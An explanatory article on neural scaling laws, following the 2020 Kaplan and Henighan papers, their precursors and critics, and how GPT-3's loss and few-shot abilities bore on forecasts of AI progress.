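# Neural scaling laws and GPT-3 as evidence about the pace of AI progress

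## What is a scaling law, and what is the scaling hypothesis?

A neural scaling law is an equation, fitted to measurements, that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of data it learns from, or the amount of computing used to train it. In January 2020, researchers at the AI lab OpenAI published such equations for language models, the kind of program that later powered ChatGPT. That May, the lab announced GPT-3, a language model over a hundred times larger than its predecessor, and its error was close to what the equations predicted. Some people concluded that powerful AI might arrive much sooner than they had thought. The scaling hypothesis, the bolder idea behind that conclusion, is that using existing methods at a much larger scale will produce much more general intelligence.

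### What a language model learns to do

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over the other 50,256 tokens.

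The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. During training, a program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and full certainty in the correct token gives zero. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. The average penalty is called the loss, and lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. Researchers measure the loss on text kept out of the training data, so that a model can't lower it by memorising the training text.

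Researchers usually measure a model's size in parameters and its data in tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at six operations per parameter per token, so one pass of a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 23 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Because such numbers are unwieldy, researchers often measure compute in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a whole day, so this run would take about 2.4 petaflop/s-days.

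### Why a power law is a straight line

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling a model's parameters multiplies its loss by about 0.95, as long as the model has plenty of data. Suppose that a model with 100 million parameters has a loss of 4.00 (an invented starting point). Three doublings then give:

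| Parameters | Loss | Logarithm of parameters | Logarithm of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.00 | 8.000 | 0.602 |
| 200 million | 3.80 | 8.301 | 0.580 |
| 400 million | 3.61 | 8.602 | 0.558 |
| 800 million | 3.43 | 8.903 | 0.535 |

On ordinary axes these points form a curve that gets flatter, because the first doubling lowers the loss by 0.20, the next by 0.19 and the next by 0.18. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on logarithmic axes every doubling moves the point 0.301 to the right and about 0.022 down. Because these steps are identical, the points form a straight line, and extending it gives a predicted loss for a model that nobody has built.

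The improvement is slow. If the loss falls 5 percent with each doubling of model size, halving it takes 13 or 14 doublings, or a model roughly ten thousand times larger. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, because text is never perfectly predictable, though they saw no sign of flattening in the range they had measured.

### Three claims that people run together

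The narrowest claim is that loss, a single number, falls predictably with scale. Testing this is straightforward but expensive. Researchers train a series of models, fit a line to their losses, then train a bigger model and check how close its loss is to the line.

A further claim is that useful abilities improve as loss falls. People want models to translate, do arithmetic or write working computer code, which researchers call downstream tasks, and a lower loss is worth the money only if the model also gets better at these. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued for expecting this in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after GPT-3 appeared. In his account, a model first cuts its loss by learning which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words tend to appear together. Once it has learned these easy regularities, fixing the remaining errors takes something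 like understanding, such as knowing whether ice cream in a freezer will melt, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can still speak.

It is hard to predict ability from loss, as an example from Branwen illustrates. A model that always matches "Janelle" with "she" beats one that guesses the pronoun at random by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is another unit of loss), yet any reader would notice the difference at once. So a tiny fall in loss may bring a large gain in ability, but we can't tell from the size of the fall which ability will appear. Branwen writes "I don't know" about what a further 30 percent drop below GPT-3's loss would bring, and also admits that the argument had never seemed convincing before GPT-3. No one could then rule out that the method needed more text than exists, or that models would go on absorbing surface facts indefinitely.

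The most ambitious claim is that scale alone leads to human-level AI. For that to be true, loss has to keep falling and abilities have to keep improving as it falls. Predicting text (or whatever else the models train on) also has to teach everything that human-level work requires, and the data, chips and money have to last until it does. Someone can therefore accept the claim about loss and reject this one. A clean straight line on a plot of loss against scale is strong evidence for the claim about loss, but much weaker evidence that scale alone leads to human-level AI.

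The scaling hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, scale is enough. Once researchers have an architecture (a design for the network) that keeps improving as it grows, they only need to train larger copies, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. In the weak version, scale is the main driver of progress, but new ideas are still needed. Branwen uses "weak scaling hypothesis" for a somewhat different view and attributes it to the Google-owned lab DeepMind. In that view, researchers must invent the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly as if rebuilding a brain one module at a time, and each piece then improves with size, so progress depends much more on invention. The distinction matters for forecasting because forecasters can use trends in computing power to roughly date progress if it comes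 mostly from scale, but nobody has a good way to predict when inventions will arrive.

### Where the idea stood before 2020

The roboticist Hans Moravec began arguing in the 1970s that computing power sets the pace of AI. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, whose work is fairly well understood. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to detect edges and motion as well as a retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated its power at 100 million MIPS. He then used a chart of how much computing $1,000 had bought in each year since 1900 to predict that cheap machines would reach that power in the 2020s.

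Moravec's earlier dates had proved too early. The 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested that human equivalence might arrive "perhaps by the next decade". In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained that the first estimates assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never happened. The dates kept moving after 1998 too. Katja Grace (2015), a researcher who studies AI forecasts, notes that by 2009 Moravec expected closing the gap to take another 20 to 30 years. A deeper problem was that the chart tracked the price of computing. That trend is real and long-lived, but the step from computing to intelligence rested on a comparison with one organ and a handful of examples from robotics.

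In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error changes with the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided the training data for each domain into portions that roughly doubled in size, then searched for the best model at each size and plotted its error. This took about 50 years of processor time in all. In every domain, error followed a power law once there was enough data for the model to do better than guessing. They expected error to level off eventually at an irreducible minimum, though none of their real tasks had reached it.

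Two of their findings bear on whether size or ideas matter more. First, the lines were much shallower than theory had suggested. Doubling the data should have cut error by 30 to 50 percent, but for word-level language models it cut error by only 4 to 5 percent. Second, better network designs moved the line down without making it steeper. Two different designs for language models produced lines with almost exactly the same slope, so a better design gave a one-time gain, while adding data continued to reduce error. Hestness and colleagues remarked that advances in architecture often depend on "unreliable epiphany", whereas engineers could control data and computing. They gave practical advice on how to debug a model and when to collect more data, and made no claim about general intelligence. Two years later, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) extended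 the approach to predict error from model size and data size together.

The historical version of the argument reached more people. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in field after field. Researchers build their knowledge of chess, Go or the human vocal tract into their systems. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a cruder method that can use more computing power overtakes it. The winning method was massive search in chess, and search combined with learning from self-play in Go. Sutton thought the field had still not absorbed this lesson. The essay is persuasive as history, but its examples are ones where scale succeeded, and it gives no measurements for estimating how much more computing power the next advance would take.

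A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity was still needed, but in different places. He argued that people still design the network, assemble the data and choose the training method, and that the best image classifiers worked because their designers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks also thought the approach was becoming too expensive for anyone but very large companies, just as Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was slowing down. Most of this counts against the strong version of the scaling hypothesis but not the weak one, since a method can need a lot of human design and still get most of its later gains from size.

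Brooks's view seems to have been the more common one. He reports that at a National Academy of Sciences workshop on deep learning that month, the idea of designing specialised structure was "much more in vogue" than Sutton's. The preference had a long history. Moravec recalls that in the 1970s the orthodox view in AI, shared by the field's co-founder John McCarthy, was that existing computers were already fast enough and that a few theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

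### GPT-2, a trend and a demonstration

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before the exchange between Sutton and Brooks. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters (1.5 billion) and more than ten times the data. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, but it began to answer questions, summarise and translate when prompted in the right way.

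GPT-2 mostly did these things badly. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) reports that it answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, and that its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. But its writing impressed people. One sample was a fluent news story about the discovery of talking unicorns.

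That story is a demonstration, a single example of what one existing system can do. It shows that such output is possible, but not how often the system produces it. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had chosen the published samples by hand and that getting a good one usually took a few tries. The story also doesn't show what a model ten times larger would do.

The same paper contained some trend evidence, meaning a series of measurements across systems that supports a prediction about systems not yet built. Radford and colleagues trained four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and gave each the same tests. On one test, which asks for the last word of a passage that makes sense only with a lot of context, the models scored 46, 55, 60 and 63 percent, from smallest to largest. Any prediction of a fifth model's score from that series would be shaky, because the gain per doubling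 in size shrank (from about six points to four, then three) and four models are too few to show whether the gains were coming to an end. OpenAI expected further improvement from more computing and data, and called this a hypothesis.

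## What did the 2020 scaling-law papers find?

The four GPT-2 models were too few to extrapolate from. Kaplan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on GPT-2, trained many more, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They varied the training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and their trend for compute spans a factor of about a hundred million. Nine months later, much of the same team published a second paper that looked for the same pattern in images, video and mathematics.

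### How the team took the measurements

Nearly all the models were Transformers, the network design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. A Transformer predicts each token by giving different weights to the tokens before it. Here, the passages were 1,024 tokens long. The training text came from about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens per step.

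Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts, a choice that mattered later. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model stores for a token in its vocabulary, and in a small model embeddings can make up most of the parameters. The researchers excluded them because the results then fell on a much cleaner line.

The trend also held for text other than pages popular with Reddit users. The same models had a slightly higher loss on books, Wikipedia and general web text, but it fell in parallel with their loss on the Reddit pages as the models grew. A power law fit the measurements visibly better than other curves, such as logarithms.

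### Three equations

The paper's main result is a set of three power laws, one for each factor that can limit a model's performance. In the table, L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, and C the training compute in petaflop/s-days. The last two columns follow from the exponents.

| What limits the loss | Fitted law | Fall in loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
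|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.076</sup> | 5.1% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / D)<sup>0.095</sup> | 6.4% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | L = (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> / C)<sup>0.050</sup> | 3.4% | about 1,000,000 times |

The equation for parameters gives the predicted loss as 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> divided by the number of parameters, all raised to the power 0.076. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this is 2.30. The large constants are the values at which the predicted loss would equal 1, and they depend on the vocabulary. The exponents matter more because they determine how fast the loss falls.

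Each law holds only while nothing else is in short supply. If a model grows but its dataset doesn't, the model starts to memorise its training text and the gains stop. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid this. The compute law also assumes researchers divide their compute well between model size and training length.

The shape of the network mattered surprisingly little. A Transformer is a stack of layers, and designers can divide a given number of parameters among many narrow layers or a few wide ones. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. The largest GPT-2 had 48 layers, each 1,600 numbers wide, and a model with only 6 layers, each 4,288 wide, came within 3 percent of its loss.

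The choice of a Transformer did matter, even though the details of its proportions mostly didn't. The team also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. These did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a model has more context to use. This fits the Baidu team's 2017 finding that a better design lowered the line without making it steeper.

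### What ten times the compute buys

With an exponent of 0.050, multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89. That is a fall of about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, because 0.050 is one twentieth, and 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. Putting numbers into the compute law gives:

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
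| 0.0000001 | 5.95 |
| 0.1 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 2.37 |
| 100,000 | 1.49 |

The halving from 5.95 to 2.98 is within the range the team measured, but the halving from 2.98 to 1.49 is extrapolation, most of it far beyond anything they had trained.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), calls this poor but predictable scaling. He notes that the poor scaling is easy to miss in the 2020 paper's famous graphs, where compute spans many powers of ten while the loss changes by only about half a power of ten. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that one more million-fold increase might be possible, but that needing another after it would probably mean "game over". Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged the diminishing returns themselves. Ord thought the result was still attractive because AI labs had so far spent very little compared with what a large company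 could afford, so they could spend much more.

All of this arithmetic uses a fitted law with no constant term, so the predicted loss goes to zero as compute grows without limit. Kaplan and colleagues expected the real loss to level off above zero, but they left out a constant term because they saw no sign of levelling off in the range they studied.

Including a floor changes the results considerably. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study fitted an equation with a floor of about 1.7. Pearce and Song (2024) compare this equation with Kaplan's in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. In Chinchilla's equation, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with compute at an exponent of 0.178, so halving that part takes about 50 times the compute, not a million times. They attribute the gap between the two exponents to Kaplan's study omitting the floor, using small models and not counting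 embeddings. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also find that omitting the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

The million-fold figure fairly describes the total loss, and Ord is right that with a floor, the total falls even more slowly than a power law as it nears that floor. But the total includes error that no model could remove, so we can infer little from the figure about how quickly the removable error shrinks, which is arguably what people who care about ability should want to know.

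### Bigger models before more data

A lab with a fixed amount of compute can train a big model briefly or a small model for a long time. Labs usually picked a model and trained it until it had nearly stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that this wastes compute, because a lab can reach a lower loss with the same amount of compute by training a larger model and stopping early.

This is because large models learn more from each token. The largest models needed almost a hundred times fewer examples than the smallest to reach the same loss. The team calculated that it is best to stop training while the loss is still about 10 percent above the level where it would settle. Compared with training to within 2 percent of that level, this approach uses a model 2.7 times larger but reaches the same loss with 65 percent less compute.

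"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. With a thousand times the compute, a lab should therefore make its model about 155 times larger and train it on about 6.5 times as many tokens. The paper says, "Big models may be more important than big data." The Chinchilla paper later put the exponent at 0.50, which means about 32 times the parameters and 32 times the data for the same increase in compute. Pearce and Song show that most of the difference arose because the 2020 paper left embeddings out of its parameter counts and studied small models.

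### Where the equations contradict each other

When Kaplan and colleagues extended their lines far enough, two of them crossed in a way that is impossible.

The problem is that the data grows too slowly under their plan. The data law gives the lowest loss that a model of any size can reach with a given number of tokens. At 1 petaflop/s-day, the plan uses up to about 40 billion tokens, and the compute law predicts a loss of 2.66, well above the data law's limit of about 1.98 for that many tokens. But each tenfold increase in compute lowers the predicted loss by 11 percent, while the extra data lowers the limit by only about 6 percent. The prediction eventually drops below the limit, and the two laws then contradict each other, because the compute law predicts a loss that no model could reach with that much data under the data law.

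The team estimated that this happens at about 10<sup>4</sup> petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7. They warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, because a tiny change in an exponent moves the crossing a long way. The rounded exponents in the table above put it nearer 10<sup>5</sup> petaflop/s-days. They described the point as still many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, which appeared four months later, came within about a factor of three of their compute estimate. Forethought puts GPT-3's training compute at 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about 3,500 petaflop/s-days.

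"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that at least one of the laws must break down at or before the crossing. More boldly, it conjectured that a model at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in text. The loss there, 1.7, would then be a rough estimate of the floor, and further scaling on text would bring little. Chinchilla's later estimate of the floor was very close to 1.7, but this is probably a coincidence. The two studies used different text and different vocabularies, and the crossing depends on a plan for dividing compute that later work revised.

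The second paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), offered a less dramatic explanation. The team reproduced the contradiction with small images and studied how models of different sizes learn during a single pass through the data. Small models learn only part of what they could from each example, so making them larger brings quick gains. Larger models come closer to learning everything they can on the first pass. Once models are near that limit, extra size helps little, and the loss can fall only as fast as new data allows.

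On this account, the compute law bends where it meets the data law, and progress continues at a slower rate. Models can still learn more from text, but labs need more of it. Henighan and colleagues called this a plausible hypothesis but said they did not know for certain. They added that the best balance between model size and data might eventually change. The contradiction between the two laws depends heavily on that balance. If data grew as fast as model size, the data limit would fall by about 10 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, and the two lines would stay nearly parallel.

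### The same curve in images, video and mathematics

Kaplan and colleagues said they did not know which of their results depended on the structure of language. The scaling laws might have merely reflected a peculiarity of text, because word frequencies also follow a power law. Under this law, known as Zipf's law, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on.

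Henighan and colleagues tested this by training Transformers on other kinds of data. They turned each kind into a sequence of tokens, so the model still predicted the next token. They converted each image into a list of colour values, read row by row, and each video into 16 compressed frames. For images with captions, they joined the image and caption tokens into one sequence. For mathematics, they used a program to generate school-style problems in algebra, calculus, probability and other topics, and counted only the answer tokens towards the loss.

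The same form of equation fitted all of them, with one addition:

L = L<sub>∞</sub> + (x<sub>0</sub> / x)<sup>α</sup>

Here x is the model's size or its training compute, and x<sub>0</sub> and α are fitted numbers. L<sub>∞</sub> is the irreducible loss, a floor that the earlier equations lacked. The rest of the loss is reducible and follows a power law. The table gives some of the fits for compute, along with the exponent for the best model size.

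| Kind of data | Irreducible loss | Exponent for compute | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | none found | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Images generated from captions | 1.93 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics (problems harder than those in training) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

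The floors can't be compared across kinds of data, because a token means something different in each. The text row reuses results from the January paper and from GPT-3. Even with GPT-3's data, the team could not estimate a floor for language.

The constant matters because a researcher who graphs the total loss without subtracting it could easily mistake a steady trend for a stalled one. For 8 × 8 images, the equation gives a loss of about 3.16 at 1 petaflop/s-day, of which 3.13 is irreducible. Ten times the compute lowers the total by less than half a percent, but it lowers the reducible part by 35 percent, just as earlier tenfold increases did.

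Henighan and colleagues interpret the floor as the true unpredictability of the data. That is reasonable for images, where their estimates of the floor from compute and from dataset size nearly agree. It can't fully explain the floor for mathematics, because every problem has one correct answer and a perfect model would have no loss. The models were tested on problems harder than any they had trained on, so that floor presumably reflects a limit on how well they could apply what they had learned to them. A fitted floor is the loss at which a particular curve flattens out, which may or may not be the lowest any system could reach.

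The smooth curves had exceptions too. Very small models did worse than the trend on video and on larger images. The team also left two types of probability problem out of the mathematics results, because larger models sometimes had a higher loss on them than smaller ones, though the larger models got more answers right.

Even so, the spread across domains made it much harder to dismiss the pattern as an accident of text. One other regularity did depend on the type of data. In text and video, the loss also follows a power law, plus a constant, in a token's position in the sequence. Images don't follow this law because their hardest pixels to predict are the first few and those near the centre. The laws for model size and compute held despite this difference.

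The researchers were most surprised by the last column of the table, which shows that the best model size grows with compute at nearly the same rate for every kind of data. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one team used the same architecture and much the same procedure throughout, so the results could share the same errors. The Chinchilla paper later showed that the rate was wrong, at least for text.

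More recent work found scaling laws in data even further removed from language. Barkeshli and colleagues generated a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, took random walks along the links, and trained small Transformers to predict the next point on each walk. The loss followed a power law even though nothing in the data did, and the fits were nearly as good as those for real text, and sometimes better.

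This result suggests that the pattern is robust, since it appears even in data with almost no structure. It also limits scaling laws as evidence about AI, because predicting a random walk only requires learning a table of probabilities. A clean power law therefore doesn't show that a model is learning anything deeper. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) adds that power laws can look similar even when they come from quite different limitations.

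In 2020 nobody had a good explanation for these results. Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. They wanted a theory that would explain their equations the way the motion of molecules explains the gas law. They listed the lack of such a theory as their first caveat, because without one it is hard to know when to trust the equations. Researchers have since made some progress. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text, one of which is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as a reader sees more of the preceding text.

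### What the papers claimed about abilities

Kaplan and colleagues measured loss and did not test their models on any tasks. They expected larger models to perform better, but they treated the link between loss and useful ability as an open question. They suggested that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do, just as smooth growth in the whole economy does not show which technologies are behind it.

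Henighan and colleagues claimed more and had some evidence for it. They took models that had learned to predict pixels and trained them further to recognise what was in a picture, using a standard set of labelled photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The error rate fell as a power law as the models got larger, and it kept falling at sizes where the pixel-prediction loss had almost reached its floor. The last small improvements in loss therefore seem to have carried a lot of useful information. Models trained from scratch on the labelled photographs did not improve steadily and began to overfit. The result is striking, but it covers only one task and required extra training on that task.

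The mathematics experiments had more mixed results. Larger models did better on problems harder than those they had trained on, but only because they had a lower training loss. When a large and a small model had the same loss on the training problems, they did about equally well on the harder ones.

The paper's appendix compares how GPT-3 models of different sizes responded when asked for the first and second presidents of the United States. For the second president, the smallest models gave almost no probability to the correct answer. Somewhat larger models favoured George Washington for both questions, and only still larger models distinguished between the two. The probability of the correct answer rose fairly smoothly with model size, even though the answers themselves switched from wrong to right.

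Neither paper gave a date for human-level AI or argued that scale would be enough to reach it. Henighan and colleagues came closest in their closing discussion, where they suggested that perhaps "many capabilities simply lie on a spectrum" that greater scale could keep unlocking. Their example was GPT-3's ability to pick up new tasks from its prompt. Researchers usually take a different approach, looking for something that models do badly and then changing the design to fix it.

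## What did GPT-3 add to the scaling laws?

The largest models that Kaplan and colleagues measured had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, and their equations for loss still held at that size, far outside the range they came from. GPT-3 could also add numbers, answer quiz questions and unscramble words after a few examples in its prompt, though OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of these tasks. The equations did not predict these abilities because they describe only loss.

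### Eight models, one recipe

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" usually means the largest, which has 96 layers and ten times the parameters of any earlier language model that used its whole network on every token. All eight share GPT-2's basic design, with a form of attention that needs less compute in some layers, and OpenAI trained each on 300 billion tokens. Little besides size differs between them, so differences in their scores mostly reflect size. The largest is 1,400 times the size of the smallest, compared with 13 times for the four GPT-2 models.

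Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team used a classifier to pick out pages that resembled better-quality text and removed near-duplicates, which cut the data from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. They added pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books and English Wikipedia, and repeated some of this text because they thought it was better than the text from Common Crawl. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

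The GPT-3 team estimated that the model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, compared with a few tens for the largest GPT-2. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that GPT-3 used about 1.7 tokens per parameter, close to what Kaplan's laws recommended. The GPT-3 paper credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would bring further gains, and with using the scaling laws to guide the choice of model size and data. OpenAI therefore relied partly on these laws for a training run that cost roughly $5 million, by Branwen's estimate in *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

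### The loss stayed close to the line

The team plotted loss against compute for the eight models and for six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. Each training run traces its own curve, which drops steeply and then flattens as the model nears the limit for its size. The power law runs along the lower edge of all the curves together, where models are using their compute efficiently. The equation for that line is

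L = 2.57 × C<sup>−0.048</sup>

where C is again in petaflop/s-days. Kaplan and colleagues had published an exponent of 0.050 four months earlier. Under their law, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 21 percent, and under the new one by 20 percent. At GPT-3's compute, the old law predicts a loss of 1.76 and the new line gives 1.73. The closeness of those two figures may be partly luck, because the GPT-3 team used a different mix of text and passages twice as long. The agreement between the exponents is better evidence.

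Brown and colleagues reported "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law over the extra two orders of magnitude, though they added that the curve might be bending slightly. A bend would not have been surprising, because GPT-3 was close to the point where Kaplan's equations contradict each other. But a small deviation could also result from incomplete training. Henighan and colleagues caution that the largest language models were still improving when training stopped, so their distance from the trend for model size may mean little. Kaplan's law for model size gives a loss of about 1.60 for a fully trained model as large as GPT-3. If GPT-3 was on the compute line, its final loss was about 8 percent above that, near the 10 percent that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended.

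The evidence is statistically thin. Only four of the models used clearly more compute than the runs behind the original law. Only GPT-3 used more than 270 petaflop/s-days, and nobody repeated that run. Still, the prediction was public and specific, and there was a wide range of compute over which the loss could have departed from the predicted curve.

Brown and colleagues also considered whether the lower loss came only from learning quirks of their training text. They tested GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet. GPT-3's loss per word was about 16 percent lower than GPT-2's, so a large part of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar text.

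### How few-shot prompting works

In 2020, the usual way to get a language model to do a particular task was fine-tuning. Researchers trained it further on thousands of labelled examples, or even hundreds of thousands, which changed its parameters and produced a specialised copy. Brown and colleagues left the parameters alone and put the task in the prompt. A prompt for translation could look like this:

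```
Translate English to French.
bread → pain
apple → pomme
cheese →
```

If the model has picked up the pattern, it continues the text with "fromage". This is a few-shot prompt with two examples, although the team typically used 10 to 100, as many as fit in the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once. A one-shot prompt has one example, and a zero-shot prompt has only the instruction. Nothing carries over to the next prompt, so the model has to pick up the task again each time.

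Training on next-token prediction can teach this skill because web text is full of repeated patterns. A page may contain a list of sums, a column of translations or a series of corrected spellings, and a model that detects the pattern partway down will predict the rest better. GPT-2 could already do this a little, and Brown and colleagues wanted to know how much better a far larger model would be at it.

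### What GPT-3 could do

The table gives GPT-3's scores on five tests, in percent. The last column is the best earlier result, usually from a model fine-tuned for the test.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| SuperGLUE (eight language tasks) | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 89.0 |
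| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | – |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | – |

LAMBADA is the last-word test on which GPT-2's gains had been shrinking. Shortly before GPT-3, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling the size of the best models had added only 1.5 percent on this test, and concluded that continuing to scale up hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the record by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them. Bisk and colleagues were still partly right, because without examples, each doubling in size added about eight points among the smallest GPT-3 models but only about one between the two largest. Much of the remaining improvement came from the examples, which showed the model that the answer was always a single word.

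On TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered from its parameters alone and still beat a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. It did less well on Natural Questions, which depends on finer details from Wikipedia. It got 30 percent right, up from GPT-2's 4 percent but below the fine-tuned system's 44.5 percent.

GPT-3 scored 71.8 on the official version of the SuperGLUE test, using 32 examples per task. That was slightly better than BERT-Large, a 2018 model that scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. GPT-3 was still far below the best fine-tuned model, so its achievement here was mostly that it needed so few examples.

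The evidence suggests that GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers to the arithmetic problems. The team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, and for 2,000 of the subtractions and found only 2. They searched for only two ways of writing each problem, so they may have missed some. GPT-3's mistakes also suggest calculation, since it often failed to carry a 1. It was much less reliable on longer numbers, with about 25 percent correct for four digits and under 10 percent for five.

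Finally, the team tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. For each model, they showed about 80 people in the United States 25 headlines, each followed by either the real article or one the model had written. People judged correctly 86 percent of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model, 76 percent for the smallest model in the family, and 52 percent for GPT-3. Random guessing would give 50 percent. With articles of about 500 words instead of 200, accuracy for GPT-3 was still 52 percent. OpenAI had picked GPT-2's unicorn story by hand, but this time a program selected the articles, so the result shows how convincing GPT-3's short articles typically were.

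The team tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they rescored each test using only questions that didn't overlap with that text. Most scores barely changed. The team marked two tests as suspect and dropped several others that were almost entirely in the training data. None of these tests is among the five in the table.

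### Where it failed

One of the SuperGLUE tasks asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, no better than chance, and rephrasing the prompt didn't help. It also struggled to say whether one sentence follows from another. On the hardest round of ANLI, which tests this ability, the smaller models scored about 33 percent, the level of chance, and GPT-3 reached only 40 percent. Brown and colleagues suspected this was partly because GPT-3 processes text in one direction, which may be a handicap when a task requires going back and forth between two passages.

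GPT-3 also did badly on reading-comprehension questions from high-school English exams, getting 47 percent right, compared with 90 percent for the best fine-tuned model. None of the GPT-3 models could reverse the letters in a word, perhaps because they process text as tokens, which are often whole words, rather than as letters. Longer pieces of writing tended to repeat or contradict themselves. GPT-3 also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge, even though its loss had fallen as predicted, which counts against Branwen's argument about ice cream in a freezer.

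However, low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because a model that fails with one prompt might have succeeded with a better one. A model that gives the right answer after a few examples can do the task, at least in that form. Branwen argued that bad prompts and the way GPT-3 splits text into tokens had held down its results.

### Why examples helped larger models more

The GPT-3 paper's most important chart for forecasting may be the one that plots average accuracy on 42 tests against model size, with separate lines for zero-, one- and few-shot prompts. All three lines rise, but the few-shot line rises fastest, which means that larger models also gained more from examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, reproduced the chart and noted that few-shot learning had been mostly absent in GPT-2.

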